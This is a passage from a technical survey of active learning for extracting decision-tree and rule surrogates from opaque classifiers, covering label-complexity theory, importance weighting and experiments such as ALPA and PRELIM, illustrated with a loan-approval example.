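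The coefficient can also be very large. Suppose the surrogate approves incomes between two cut-offs. "Decline everyone" differs from "approve a slice of width 0.001" on only 0.1% of inputs, but the slice could be anywhere, so surrogates this close to "decline everyone" can disagree with it anywhere in the range. The ratio of 100% to 0.1% is 1,000, and it grows without limit as the slice narrows. An analyst who has seen only refusals needs on the order of 1,000 queries to find such a slice, whatever the selection rule, and can begin bisection only after finding it.

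*Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) gives the first explicit bound on the coefficient for decision trees. For trees of depth $k$ on a data set of $n$ inputs, the coefficient is at most of order $(\ln n)^k$. The bound holds when no path from root to leaf tests the same feature twice and the inputs fill a regular grid.

The saving shrinks if either assumption fails. Two tests on the same feature can isolate a thin slice, as in the interval example, and the coefficient then grows at least as fast as $n^{1/m}$, where $m$ is the number of features. For 10,000 inputs this is 100 with two features but only 1.6 with 20, so the theorem is a serious concern only for data with few features. The grid assumption matters more. If the features all rise together and the inputs lie on a diagonal line, a tree can isolate any single input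 with two tests on different features. The coefficient is then $n$, its largest possible value. Real loan data lie somewhere between a grid and a diagonal, since income, savings and loan size tend to rise together. The loan tree may also need to test whether income is above 30,000 and then whether it is above 60,000, which violates the assumption about repeated features.

Even when both assumptions hold, the result describes how the number of queries grows with the pool size $n$, not how many queries a particular pool will need. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs a number of queries polynomial in $\ln n$, but one factor in the bound is $(\ln n)^{2k+2}$. For depth 3 and a pool of 10,000 applications, that factor alone is about 52 million, while labelling the entire pool takes only 10,000 queries. The factor drops below $n$ only for pools of more than about 200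 billion applications.

### One threshold for two intervals

The loan tree is probably misspecified, and a small example shows how that can cause problems. Inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$. The network outputs 1 on $[0.2,0.25]$ and on $[0.6,1]$, and 0 elsewhere. The surrogate outputs 1 above a single threshold and 0 below it. The best threshold is 0.6, which is wrong only on $[0.2,0.25]$ and has a fidelity of 95%. A threshold of 0.2 is wrong between 0.25 and 0.6 and has a fidelity of 65%.

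Suppose the analyst spends the whole budget on boundary sampling and spreads the queries equally within 0.02 of the three points where the network's output changes. A threshold of 0.6 is right on all the queries around 0.6 but wrong on half of those around 0.2 and 0.25. A threshold of 0.2 is right on all the queries around 0.2 but wrong on half of those around 0.25 and 0.6. Each is wrong on one third of the sample, and all other thresholds do worse. The two therefore tie in the fitting program, although the 0.6 threshold has a fidelity of 95% and the 0.2 threshold only 65%. More queries of the same kind don't break the tie, and if slightly more of them fall near 0.2 than near 0.6, the program will tend to choose the worse threshold. This may be one reason boundary sampling has failed in some experiments.

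Twenty uniform queries would almost always be enough to show that threshold 0.6 fits better than threshold 0.2. About eight would fall between 0.2 and 0.6, where the two thresholds give different outputs, and about seven of those eight labels would match threshold 0.6. The chance that threshold 0.2 fits the 20 labels at least as well is about 1.3%.

Bisection fails less often here, but when it does, the analyst can't tell from the answers. Suppose the analyst knows that the network outputs 0 at the bottom of the range and 1 at the top, queries one random point and bisects from there. If the random point falls between 0.2 and 0.25, which happens 5% of the time, the network returns 1 and the search closes in on 0.2. Every later query lies below the first one, where a threshold of 0.2 fits perfectly, so no answer contradicts that threshold. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance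 Weighted Active Learning*, point out that several early active learning algorithms have this defect and might not find the best surrogate, even with unlimited queries, when no surrogate fits perfectly.

Disagreement between surrogates is a better guide in this example. An analyst who suspects that the threshold is either 0.2 or 0.6 can draw queries uniformly from the range between them. Every query then helps to distinguish the two thresholds, so the analyst needs only 40% as many as with uniform sampling over the whole range.

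### Repairing the sample with importance weights

An importance weight is the density of an input under the evaluation distribution, $\mu(x)$, divided by the density with which the analyst samples it, $q(x)$. Weighting each mismatch by $w(x)=\mu(x)/q(x)$ recovers the original objective on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim q}\big[w(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{g(X)\neq f(X)\}\big]=\int \frac{\mu(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{g(x)\neq f(x)\}\,q(x)\,dx=\Pr_{X\sim\mu}[g(X)\neq f(X)].$$

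In the two-interval example, if the analyst draws half the queries uniformly and half near the boundaries, the sampling density is at least half the uniform density everywhere, so no weight exceeds 2. The weight is about 0.21 near the boundaries, where queries are plentiful.

| Threshold | True disagreement | Boundary queries only | Half uniform, unweighted | Half uniform, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
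| 0.6 | 5% | 33.3% | 19.2% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 35% |

Here threshold 0.6 has the lower disagreement on the half-uniform sample even without weights, but that result depends on how the boundary queries are spread. If 80% of the boundary queries had gone to the change at 0.2 and 10% to each of the others, the unweighted disagreement would be 25% for threshold 0.6 and 22.5% for threshold 0.2, and the program would wrongly choose 0.2. The weighted disagreement would still average 5% for 0.6 and 35% for 0.2.

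If all the queries sit near the boundaries, no weighting helps. Every sampled point has the same weight, 0.12, and the weighted disagreement is 4% for both thresholds. The analyst has no labels between 0.27 and 0.58, where threshold 0.2 is always wrong. A second network that differed from the first only by outputting 1 from 0.28 to 0.57 would return identical labels on this sample, but for it threshold 0.2 would have a fidelity of 94% and threshold 0.6 only 66%. Any method that uses only these labels must choose the same threshold for both networks, and that choice will be badly wrong for one of them.

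Computing the weights also requires knowing the evaluation distribution. When the distribution of future inputs is uncertain, the analyst has to estimate the density ratio, which is harder.

### Evidence that the weights matter

In *Active Learning for Misspecified Models*, Sugiyama (2006) measured how much ignoring misspecification can increase error. He fitted quadratic curves to 100 noisy values of a function with a cubic term of adjustable size. Two active methods chose how widely to spread the inputs, then one used an ordinary fit and the other a weighted fit. The table gives the mean squared error over 100 runs, multiplied by 1,000.

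| Size of cubic term | Random inputs | Chosen inputs, unweighted | Chosen inputs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct model) | 2.60 | 1.34 | 1.99 |
| 0.04 | 2.62 | 3.27 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 | 6.87 | 303 | 5.94 |

When the model is correct, the weights only add variance, so the unweighted method does better. A cubic term of 0.04 is almost invisible on a plot but is enough to make the unweighted method worse than random sampling. With a term of 0.5, the unweighted method's error is 44 times that of random sampling, while the weighted method still does about 14% better than random sampling.

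*Active Learning in Approximately Linear Regression* (Sugiyama, 2006) explains the pattern. If the model misfits the target by $\delta$, an unweighted fit has a squared bias of order $\delta^2$ however many labels the learner collects. With weights, the squared bias shrinks in proportion to $\delta^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of labels.

These gains may not carry over to a network, because Sugiyama's criteria choose inputs to reduce the effect of random noise in the labels, and a deterministic network's labels have no such noise. He also quotes a formula by Kanamori and Shimodaira that splits the error of a weighted fit into a part due to noise and a part due to misfit. Only the misfit part remains for a deterministic network, and reducing it means querying more often where even the best surrogate is far from the network's output. The analyst can't know those places in advance, but a first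 round of random queries would give a rough map.

*Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* (Bach, 2007) reached a similar conclusion for a family that includes logistic regression. Sampling from anything other than the evaluation distribution generally leaves a bias that more data won't remove, unless the model is correct or the learner uses importance weights. Very uneven weights can make the fit unstable, so Bach's algorithm estimates the error of different mixtures of the full importance weights and milder ones to find a compromise.

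### What the weights cost

Beygelzimer and colleagues turned the idea into a general method for a stream of inputs. For each application $x_t$, the program computes a probability $p_t$ and queries the network with that probability. It weights each label by $1/p_t$, then picks the surrogate with the lowest weighted error. If $p_t$ never falls below some fixed $p_{\min} > 0$, the method converges to the best surrogate in the class, whether or not that class contains the network's function.

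The guarantee on the number of labels is loose. In the worst case, the method needs up to $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as random sampling, which is 8 times as many when $p_{\min}$ is 0.5 and 200 times as many when it is 0.1. A second version sets $p_t$ to the spread of the surviving surrogates' predictions for $x_t$. It needs no minimum and is never much worse than labelling everything.

They also tested a practical variant with decision trees, using ten bootstrapped trees to set the probability of querying each record, with a minimum of 0.1. On census income data, a tree fitted after querying 40% of the training records had an error of 14.1%, compared with 14.5% for one fitted to all 4,000. On a letter-recognition data set, the method queried 75% of the records and had an error of 13.8%, compared with 13.0% for full labelling. Both tests used the true labels. They compared the method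 only with labelling the full training set, so the saving may not have come from how the queries were chosen.

Those weights suit a stream. In a pool, each application drops out once the analyst has queried it, which changes the odds for the rest. For the $m$-th of $M$ queries from a pool of $N$, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive the weight

$$w_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right),$$

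where $q_m$ is the probability with which the program picked that application. If it picks at random, every weight is 1. If it always takes the highest-scoring candidate, all the others have zero probability and no weights can fully remove the bias. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either turning the scores into probabilities or picking at random some fixed share of the time.

Picking half the queries at random and half by top score makes the top-scoring half nearly useless to the weighted fit. With 500 queries from a pool of 10,000, the formula gives each random pick a weight of about 2 and each top-scoring pick a weight of at most about 0.05, so the fit depends almost entirely on the 250 random queries. Spreading the probability over many promising candidates avoids this. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the best probabilities are proportional to each input's loss, which for fidelity means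 sampling only where the surrogate and the network disagree. This requires already knowing the labels, but the closer the sampling comes to it, the more the weighted method gains.

They found that the weights improved linear regression but slightly harmed neural networks. They explain that a flexible model fits its training data too closely, which makes its error look too small, while active sampling favours hard inputs, which makes the error look too large. These biases partly cancel, and the weights remove only the sampling bias. They did not test trees. A depth-3 tree fitted to several hundred labels has little room to overfit, so it probably behaves more like linear regression, while a deep tree with a handful of examples per leaf may behave more like a neural network.

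### How much saving survives misspecification

Weights correct the objective without restoring the logarithmic rates. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy credit Matti Kääriäinen with proving in 2006 that misspecification can force a learner to use on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, the same as random sampling, even when the labels contain no noise. An analyst fitting a small tree to a deterministic network is in this situation.

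To see why, suppose only one leaf's prediction is undecided, between "approve" and "decline". The network approves 50.5% of the applications in that leaf, in a pattern too intricate for the tree to capture. Within the leaf, the labels therefore look like coin tosses, and it takes about 40,000 labels to confirm by a margin of two standard errors that approvals are in the majority. No selection rule based on the tree helps, because the tree treats all the applications in the leaf alike. However, the wrong choice lowers fidelity within the leaf by only one percentage point.

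The size of the remaining saving depends on how good the best surrogate is. Let $\eta$ be its error, and let $v$ be the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible combination. To come within $\varepsilon$ of $\eta$ in the hardest cases, the lower bounds that Beygelzimer and colleagues compare are of order

$$\frac{v\,\eta}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for random sampling}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{v\,\eta^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for active learning.}$$

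The ratio is $1/\eta$. If the best loan tree has a fidelity of 0.91, choosing queries can cut the number of labels by a factor of about 11 in these cases, ignoring constants. If the best fidelity is 0.75, the factor is 4. The learner needs fewer labels because it can stop querying regions where all good surrogates agree. There are few such regions when a small tree imitates a complicated network, so choosing queries helps least when the surrogate's fidelity is lowest.

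Soltani Moakhar and colleagues show how a learner can use this without knowing $\eta$. For a single threshold, their algorithm keeps a range of candidate thresholds. In each round, it labels a few random points within the range and discards the thresholds that are clearly worse than another. If the best threshold has an error below 1/16 within the range, the range at least halves. If the range doesn't halve, that error must be fairly high, and one larger random sample from the range is enough to find a threshold whose total error is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the best possible. In the two-interval example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the disagreement would be at most 5.5%. In a test with ten million points and 10% of the labels wrong, the algorithm succeeded more than 90% of the time. Unlike bisection, it draws random points from the whole remaining range, so a single misleading label does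 not permanently send it in the wrong direction.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy recover the fast rates by letting the surrogate abstain. If "don't know" counts as 0.49 of an error, slightly less than the 0.5 expected from a coin toss, the number of labels needed for a single threshold grows only with $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$, even under misspecification. Abstention suits an explanation, since readers can see from a leaf marked "unclear" that the tree doesn't describe the network there. But the bound also includes a factor of $1/0.01^2=10{,}000$, and the method may return a classifier from outside the original class. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) also obtains guarantees under misspecification with a learner that can leave the class. This hardly matters for prediction, but an analyst who wanted a small tree might end up with an unreadable combination of trees.

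### Dividing queries among the leaves

When the network outputs a number, each leaf of the surrogate predicts an average, and theory gives an exact rule for dividing the budget. Goetz, Tewari and Zimmerman (2018), in *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Regression Using Purely Random Trees*, start from a tree whose splits are already fixed. Leaf $k$ contains a share $p_k$ of the evaluation distribution, and the labels within it have variance $\sigma_k^2$. For a deterministic network, this variance is simply the spread of its outputs across the leaf. If the analyst queries $n_k$ random inputs from each leaf, the error in estimating the averages adds

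$$\sum_k \frac{p_k\sigma_k^2}{n_k}$$

to the squared disagreement. For a total of $n$ queries, the sum is smallest when one more query would bring the same benefit in every leaf, that is, when $p_k\sigma_k^2/n_k^2$ is equal across leaves. This gives

$$n_k=n\,\frac{\sqrt{p_k}\,\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sqrt{p_j}\,\sigma_j}.$$

Suppose a tree has two leaves. One holds 90% of applicants, and the network's default probabilities within it have a standard deviation of 0.05. The other holds 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The rule sends 57% of the queries to the small leaf, while random sampling would send 10%. Random sampling needs about 3.5 times as many queries to estimate the leaf averages equally well.

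With 500 queries, the rule lowers the tree's total squared disagreement by only about 1% compared with random sampling, because estimation error is a small part of the total. The estimation error is about 0.00002 under the rule and 0.00009 under random sampling. The remaining 0.00625 arises because the tree gives every applicant in a leaf the same number, and no choice of queries can remove it.

A natural version of uncertainty sampling makes $n_k$ proportional to the variance $\sigma_k^2$. Substituting this into the sum gives $\sum_k\sigma_k^2/n$, the same as random sampling. In this example, the rule gives the variable leaf 94% of the queries, which is so many that the common leaf loses as much accuracy as the rare one gains. Goetz and colleagues tested this version and found that it sometimes did worse than random sampling.

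Their own method uses half the budget to estimate the variances and the other half to move towards the ideal allocation. It beat random sampling on simulated data. On real data about wine quality and chemical reactions, the gains were smaller, and the method did slightly worse than random sampling when the final model was an ordinary decision tree. They suspect that the random trees used to choose the queries could not adapt to some features mattering more than others. An earlier result they cite shows that, for functions that change at a limited rate and labels that are equally noisy everywhere, active learning improves the error by at most a constant factor, however large the budget.

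### What the theorems leave out about greedy trees

An ordinary tree-learning program is greedy. It finds the test that best separates the classes at the root, keeps that test, and repeats the search within each branch. The theorems on classification instead assume that the learner can find the surrogate with the lowest error on its labels. The theorems on dividing queries among leaves assume that the splits are chosen without using the labels.

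A greedy program can miss the best tree even with perfect data. Suppose the network approves large loans for high earners and small loans for low earners, and declines everyone else. If the four groups are equally common, a tree of depth 2 reproduces the network exactly. But splitting on either income or loan size alone leaves half of each branch approved, so neither split improves purity, and the program may start with an irrelevant feature instead. The gap between the fitted tree and the best tree therefore comes partly from too few labels and partly from the search, and the label-complexity theorems cover only the first.

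Selective querying also interferes with the search because purity scores depend on the proportions of the sample. A sample with many borderline applications can make a useful root test look worthless, or a worthless one look useful. Importance weights correct the scores on average if the tree learner accepts weighted examples. Beygelzimer and colleagues avoided this requirement by using the weights to decide which examples to keep, then giving the tree learner the resulting unweighted set.

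Greedy tree-fitting programs can also be unstable. A greedy program keeps a single tree, and when two possible root tests are nearly tied, one new label can change the root test and every leaf below it. Queries aimed at one uncertain leaf may then be scattered over several new ones. The algorithm of Soltani Moakhar and colleagues avoids this because it tracks every surviving tree and never brings back a discarded one, so the disputed region can only shrink. However, Beygelzimer and colleagues note that such lists of trees are generally too long to compute.

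For very small trees, though, exact solvers can find the best fit, and the Rashomon sets of Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick come close to a list of the surviving trees. Using these tools removes most of the search problem. The guarantees still don't transfer automatically, because Soltani Moakhar and colleagues draw random inputs from the whole region where the surviving trees disagree, while a committee usually queries the single input with the most disagreement. Drawing at random from that region would bring practice closer to the theory.

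## Experiments that query near the network's decision boundary

The main line of experiments on boundary sampling for readable surrogates began with support vector machines rather than neural networks. A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary where it leaves the widest gap between the classes. The boundary's position depends only on the support vectors, which are the training examples at the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side. Support vectors typically lie close to the boundary.

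### From support vectors to any classifier

Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009) used the support vectors to locate the boundary. Their algorithm, ALBA (Active Learning-Based Approach), generates extra inputs close to the support vectors, labels them with the support vector machine, and adds them to the data for an ordinary rule learner. They argue that a rule learner most needs help near the boundary because most of the noise in a data set lies there. They report that the extra inputs made the rules more accurate and easier to understand on several public data sets.

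The extra inputs may have improved the rules for reasons other than their location. They enlarged the training set, and the support vector machine labeled them, which smooths over much of the noise in the original labels. Either change could improve the rules by itself. Also, when the classes overlap heavily, a large share of the training examples become support vectors, so inputs generated close to them are spread over much of the data.

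One of ALBA's early successors, *Analytical CRM in banking and finance using SVM* (Farquad, Ravi and Bapi Raju, 2012), added a step that first discards unhelpful features, and then used decision trees to turn the enlarged data into rules about bank customers. Neural networks have no support vectors, so these methods don't carry over to them directly.

Junqué de Fortuny and Martens (2014), in *Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction*, removed the restriction. Their algorithm, ALPA, which a journal published in 2015, needs only the model's outputs. It finds the boundary by looking for training inputs on which the model has low confidence. Arzamasov and colleagues set out its generator in five steps:

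1. Query the model on all the training inputs and keep those with the least certain outputs. The suggested share is one fifth.
2. For each of these, find the nearest training input that the model puts in the other class.
3. Sort the pairs by distance, closest first.
4. For each pair, generate a new input somewhere on the line between the two.
5. Repeat step 4 until there are enough new inputs.

The model then labels the new inputs, and any tree or rule learner can use them. The suggested maximum is 2.5 new inputs for every training input. With 400 past loan applications, ALPA would start from the 80 least certain ones and generate up to 1,000 new ones. To reach 1,000, it would place twelve on each line and a thirteenth on the lines for the 40 closest pairs.

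Suppose the bank's network narrowly approves an applicant with an income of 42,000 and debts of 5,000, and the nearest declined applicant has an income of 38,000 and debts of 9,000. A new input 30% of the way from the first applicant to the second has an income of 40,800 and debts of 6,200. The network's decision on this input shows which side of the boundary it is on.

ALPA draws these points at random, so it locates the boundary much less precisely than bisection. If the decision is equally likely to change anywhere on the line, twelve random points narrow the boundary's location to a gap averaging one seventh of the line's length, whereas twelve bisection queries would narrow it to 1/4,096. However, the random draws also put some inputs well away from the boundary, and fitting a small tree requires labels there too.

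Junqué de Fortuny and Martens tested ALPA on 25 data sets of varying size, extracting trees and rules from neural networks, support vector machines and random forests. They report that it did significantly better than traditional rule induction in accuracy and fidelity. *Active learning-based rule extraction for regression* (2012) presented an earlier version for numerical outputs, which also improved accuracy and fidelity.

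Both comparisons were with rule learners that had no generated inputs, not with a random baseline. Traditional rule induction also learns from true labels, so a learner that sees the model's labels has an advantage on fidelity even without query selection.

### A test with surrogate size controlled

Arzamasov and colleagues compared more than a dozen generators, including ALPA's. Their framework, PRELIM, labels generated inputs with an opaque model and adds them to a small training set. Its versions differ only in the generator.

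They had found earlier comparisons inconclusive. Of the 21 rule-extraction methods in their review, only three came with a test against another such method, and only one with a carefully tuned baseline. They say ALPA's evaluation matched the size of the extracted models to that of the baseline models, but didn't limit the size of the baselines.

PRELIM's 30 data sets all had two classes and only numerical features. For each data set and each training size (100 or 400 examples), the team made 25 random splits into training and test data, so every average covers about 750 runs. The opaque models were random forests and boosted trees. Three kinds of decision tree served as surrogates:

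- Loosely limited trees could keep splitting any group of more than ten examples.
- Compact trees could have at most eight leaves.
- For tuned trees, cross-validation chose a limit of between 2 and 128 leaves, and trees fitted with generated data could have no more leaves than the tuned tree fitted without it.

Almost every generator made the loosely limited trees more accurate. But with 400 training examples, six generators, including ALPA's, tended to make the compact and tuned trees less accurate than they were with no extra data. Arzamasov and colleagues give two reasons: limiting or tuning the size gives a better baseline, which is harder to beat, and some generators help only when the surrogate is allowed many rules.

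The gain for trees with loose size limits is poor evidence for boundary sampling, because nearly any extra inputs produced it. Part of the gain may also come from having a bigger tree. When splitting stops at ten examples, a tree fitted to 1,400 examples can have about three and a half times as many leaves as one fitted to 400.

Four generators improved both the accuracy and the fidelity of the compact and tuned trees and left the number of leaves almost unchanged. All four spread their inputs around the whole training set rather than along the boundary. Arzamasov and colleagues recommend one of them, kernel density estimation, which picks a training example at random and adds a little Gaussian noise to every feature. With 400 examples and bell-shaped features, their formula sets the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.27 times the feature's own. If applicants' incomes have a standard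 deviation of 20,000, the noise added to them has a standard deviation of about 5,400. This generator closed 17% to 41% of the accuracy gap between the opaque model and a compact or tuned tree fitted to the original data.

Another of the four, SMOTE, works in almost the same way as ALPA. It picks a training example and one of its five nearest neighbours, then gives each feature a random value between theirs. ALPA also generates inputs between neighbours, but starts only from uncertain inputs and pairs each with one from the other class. SMOTE is therefore the study's closest equivalent to a random baseline for ALPA, except that it supplied many more inputs.

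Arzamasov and colleagues also fitted lists of at most eight if-then rules with two standard programs, IREP and its successor RIPPER. The table shows the fidelity of these lists to a random forest, in percentage points above that of a model that always predicts the more common class.

| Inputs added to the training examples | IREP, 100 examples | RIPPER, 100 examples | IREP, 400 examples | RIPPER, 400 examples |
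|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but training examples repeated | 5.4 | 4.1 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Same training inputs, labelled by the forest | 4.8 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| ALPA's boundary inputs | 5.3 | 4.6 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Uniformly random inputs | 5.9 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| SMOTE | 9.7 | 7.9 | 11.0 | 8.4 |
| Kernel density estimation | 11.0 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 8.8 |
| Real unlabelled records | 13.2 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 10.9 |

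ALPA's inputs brought almost no gain over the second row, which adds only second copies of the training inputs with the forest's labels. The two rows never differ by more than half a point. With boosted trees in place of the forest, ALPA's inputs did worse than the second copies in all four cases, by 0.3 to 0.9 points.

For the table's first row, Arzamasov and colleagues copied the training examples until they had roughly 10,000, about as many as in the enlarged data sets, because IREP and RIPPER find few rules in a small data set. They report that rules learned from the examples without copying were about as good as those from another generator, which adds back only the training examples that the forest classifies correctly. That generator's fidelity scores were 2.3, 3.9, 7.2 and 5.9, in the order of the table's columns.

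Compared with those four figures, which stand in for the ordinary baseline, ALPA's inputs raised fidelity in every column, by 0.7 to 3.0 points. Compared with the repeated examples, they raised it only for RIPPER, by about half a point, and lowered it for IREP. Repeating examples adds no information about the forest, but it makes the rule learners add rules more readily. In an experiment that compares ALPA's enlarged data with the original small data set, this effect would look like a benefit of boundary sampling.

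Rule lists fitted with kernel density estimation were more accurate than those fitted to the repeated examples in 65% to 80% of runs, depending on the program, the opaque model and the number of examples. These runs are much weaker evidence than 750 independent trials would be, because the 25 splits of each data set share many records.

### Why the results differ

Surrogate size is the most likely reason that ALPA did well in its own evaluation and badly in PRELIM. When a surrogate has only one threshold, boundary queries can fail to distinguish a good position for it from a bad one, as in the earlier example of a network that outputs 1 on two separate intervals. The same queries work very well for a tree big enough to follow the whole boundary.

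In that example, the network's output changes at 0.2, 0.25 and 0.6, so a tree with four leaves, and therefore three thresholds, can match it exactly. With 100 uniform queries, the tree's thresholds are each off by 0.005 on average, and its fidelity is about 98.5%. If the analyst instead puts all 100 queries within 0.02 of one of these changes, the queries there are 8.3 times as dense, and fidelity rises to about 99.8%.

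| Surrogate | 100 uniform queries | 100 queries near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Two leaves (one threshold) | about 94.5% | about 95% or 65%, nearly at random |
| Four leaves (three thresholds) | about 98.5% | about 99.8% |

Boundary sampling thus removes most of the four-leaf tree's remaining error, but the two-leaf tree can lose 30 points. The loan tree is closer to the two-leaf case, because its eight leaves are unlikely to follow a network's boundary through many features.

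The tuned baselines probably account for another part of the difference. A tree that splits until its groups are very small will fit noise in a 400-example data set, and almost any sensible extra data will correct some of that. Limiting the tree to eight leaves prevents many of the same errors without extra data, so the generator has less to correct and any harm it does becomes visible. PRELIM changed the limit on the surrogate and the quality of the baseline at the same time, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

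The number of generated inputs is a weaker explanation for why the baseline beat ALPA. Arzamasov and colleagues followed the settings that Junqué de Fortuny and Martens suggest, so ALPA had as many new inputs as its design calls for. It also had more data than the baseline.

ALPA should have been able to avoid falling behind, because Arzamasov and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the number of boundary inputs, with zero as an option. But that choice is difficult with so little data. If a tree is right 80% of the time, its accuracy estimated from 400 examples has a standard error of two percentage points. Comparing two trees on the same examples reduces the noise, but cross-validation could still easily miss a loss of half a point.

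The number of inputs matters for the ranking of the generators. For trees, ALPA supplied at most 1,000 inputs and kernel density estimation 99,600. For rule lists, the other generators supplied up to 9,900. More inputs do not guarantee higher fidelity. With 400 training examples, uniformly random inputs gave lower fidelity than ALPA's, even though there were about ten times as many. But PRELIM doesn't show whether an analyst limited to 1,000 queries should place them near the boundary or around the whole training set. Finding out would require running SMOTE or kernel density estimation with a limit of 1,000 inputs.

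Small training sets may also have hurt ALPA in another way, because its pairs can be far apart when the data are sparse. Half of PRELIM's data sets have 16 features or more. If 400 points were spread evenly over 16 independent features, a box large enough to contain one point on average would cover 69% of each feature's range, compared with 5% for two features. Real features are correlated, which brings neighbours closer, but a line between two applicants from opposite classes can still run a long way from the boundary and pass through combinations of feature values that no applicant has. Some of ALPA's 25 data sets may have been large enough to avoid this problem.

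The two studies also used different opaque models, but both included random forests, so this can't be the whole explanation. A forest or a set of boosted trees changes its output in steps, each at a fixed value of a single feature, and a surrogate tree can copy any one of these steps with one test. A neural network's boundary can slope across several features, and a tree has to approximate that slope with a series of steps. Small trees therefore probably fit networks less well than they fit forests, and the worse a surrogate fits, the more boundary queries can skew it. If so, PRELIM's finding should hold at least as strongly for networks. Neither study tests this directly, because Arzamasov and colleagues controlled surrogate size but used no networks, while Junqué de Fortuny and Martens used networks but didn't control size.

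The opposite strategy, querying far from the boundary, has been tested even less. Arzamasov and colleagues mention a 1999 method for neural networks by Krishnan and colleagues whose generator does almost the reverse of ALPA's, but they left it out because they found its description unclear. Inputs from well inside each class could suit a small surrogate better than boundary inputs, since they show the broad regions that a few leaves can capture.

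### Letting an optimiser choose the level of uncertainty

Ghose and Ravindran did not commit themselves to either strategy, but left the choice of uncertainty levels to an optimiser. Their procedure works as follows:

1. They train a large model, adjust its probabilities to match observed frequencies, and compute its uncertainty on every training example.
2. The optimiser proposes seven numbers. Five of them shape a flexible curve that gives the odds of drawing an example at each level of uncertainty. The sixth sets the sample size, between 1,000 and 10,000, and the seventh sets the share of the sample that comes from the original data regardless of uncertainty.
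3. A standard program fits a small tree to the sample, and a separate validation set provides its score.
4. The optimiser uses the scores so far to propose new numbers. For trees, this repeats 3,000 times.
5. The best settings produce the final tree, which they evaluate on a third set of examples.

They expected room for improvement because greedy programs often miss the best small tree. For example, a tree of depth 5 can have up to 32 leaves, but a greedy program seldom produces that many. A different mix of examples can lead it to choose better tests without making the tree larger. In a demonstration on artificial two-class data, the F1 score of a depth-5 tree rose from 0.63 to 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the boosted trees that guided it.

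The main experiments used 13 public data sets, with boosted trees or a random forest as the large model. The optimiser's final curves gave considerable weight to examples on which the large model was fairly certain, as well as to borderline ones. The next table shows median improvements in F1 score, calculated from Ghose and Ravindran's results for individual data sets. Each improvement is relative to a tree of the same depth fitted to the original training data, and is given as a percentage of that tree's score.

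| Tree depth | Guided by boosted trees | Guided by a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% |

Here the smallest trees gained the most, the reverse of PRELIM's pattern. The two results are compatible. ALPA always adds inputs near the boundary, whether or not the surrogate can use them. Ghose and Ravindran's optimiser scores each mix of examples by how well the small tree performs, so it can move away from the boundary when borderline examples make the tree worse. A deep tree has enough splits to do well on the original data, so it gains little from a different mix.

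Most of the large gains came from data sets with many classes. With boosted trees as the guide, trees of depth 3 improved by more than 30% on four of the seven data sets with three or more classes. On the six with two classes, like the loan example, the largest gain was 7% and the median was below 1%.

Even these figures are somewhat inflated. Whenever the new tree scored worse than the original one, Ghose and Ravindran recorded an improvement of 0%, reasoning that an analyst could always go back to the original data. This hides losses and turns noise into apparent gains. If the true improvement were zero and the measured improvement varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the average recorded improvement would still be 0.4 points.

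It is also unclear how much the large model's uncertainty contributed. In earlier work, Ghose and Ravindran ran the same kind of search without a large model, fitting a preliminary decision tree and letting the optimiser choose how often to sample from each of its leaves. One of the two uncertainty-guided versions beat this older method in 88.8% of cases for linear classifiers, a clear advantage, but in only 63.5% for small decision trees. Two versions competing against one would win about 67% of the time by chance, ignoring ties. For trees, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from searching for a good training distribution, and little from knowing where the large model is uncertain.

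The main results involved no neural networks. In one application, however, Ghose and Ravindran used a recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, to guide a decision tree that classifies text by short strings of characters. That tree also became more accurate.

All these scores compare the trees with the true labels, but an analyst could run the same search for fidelity by using the network's labels instead. This would take a modest number of queries, because the network has to label each training and validation input only once for all 3,000 trees. But the best of 3,000 scores is partly luck. With 1,000 validation inputs and a standard error of about one percentage point, the winning tree could look as much as three points better than it is, so the analyst would need fresh queries to measure its fidelity.

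## Experiments that query where the surrogate is unsure

A surrogate can be unsure about a group of applicants because the network's labels for them conflict or because there are few labels for them. Entropy and margin respond mainly to conflicting labels. The main experiments with readable surrogates have instead looked for regions with too few labels or tried to predict where the surrogate is wrong.

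### Settling a choice between rule edits

Lu and Ester's algorithm, Active Decision Set Induction, imitates a two-class network with a set of if-then rules. An input counts as positive if it satisfies at least one rule. The search starts with no rules. At each step, the algorithm lists the possible edits, such as adding a rule or changing a condition, and scores each by the fidelity of the resulting rule set, minus a penalty for every rule.

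With few labels, the edit with the best score may simply have been lucky. The algorithm therefore gives each score a lower and an upper bound:

$$L_a=\hat Q_a-\beta\sqrt{\frac{\rho_0}{\rho_a}},\qquad U_a=\hat Q_a+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\rho_0}{\rho_a}}.$$

Here $\hat Q_a$ is the estimated score after edit $a$, and $\beta$ sets the level of caution. The density $\rho_a$ is the number of labelled inputs that satisfy the edited rule, divided by the volume of input space the rule covers, and $\rho_0$ is the density of the original data over the whole input space.

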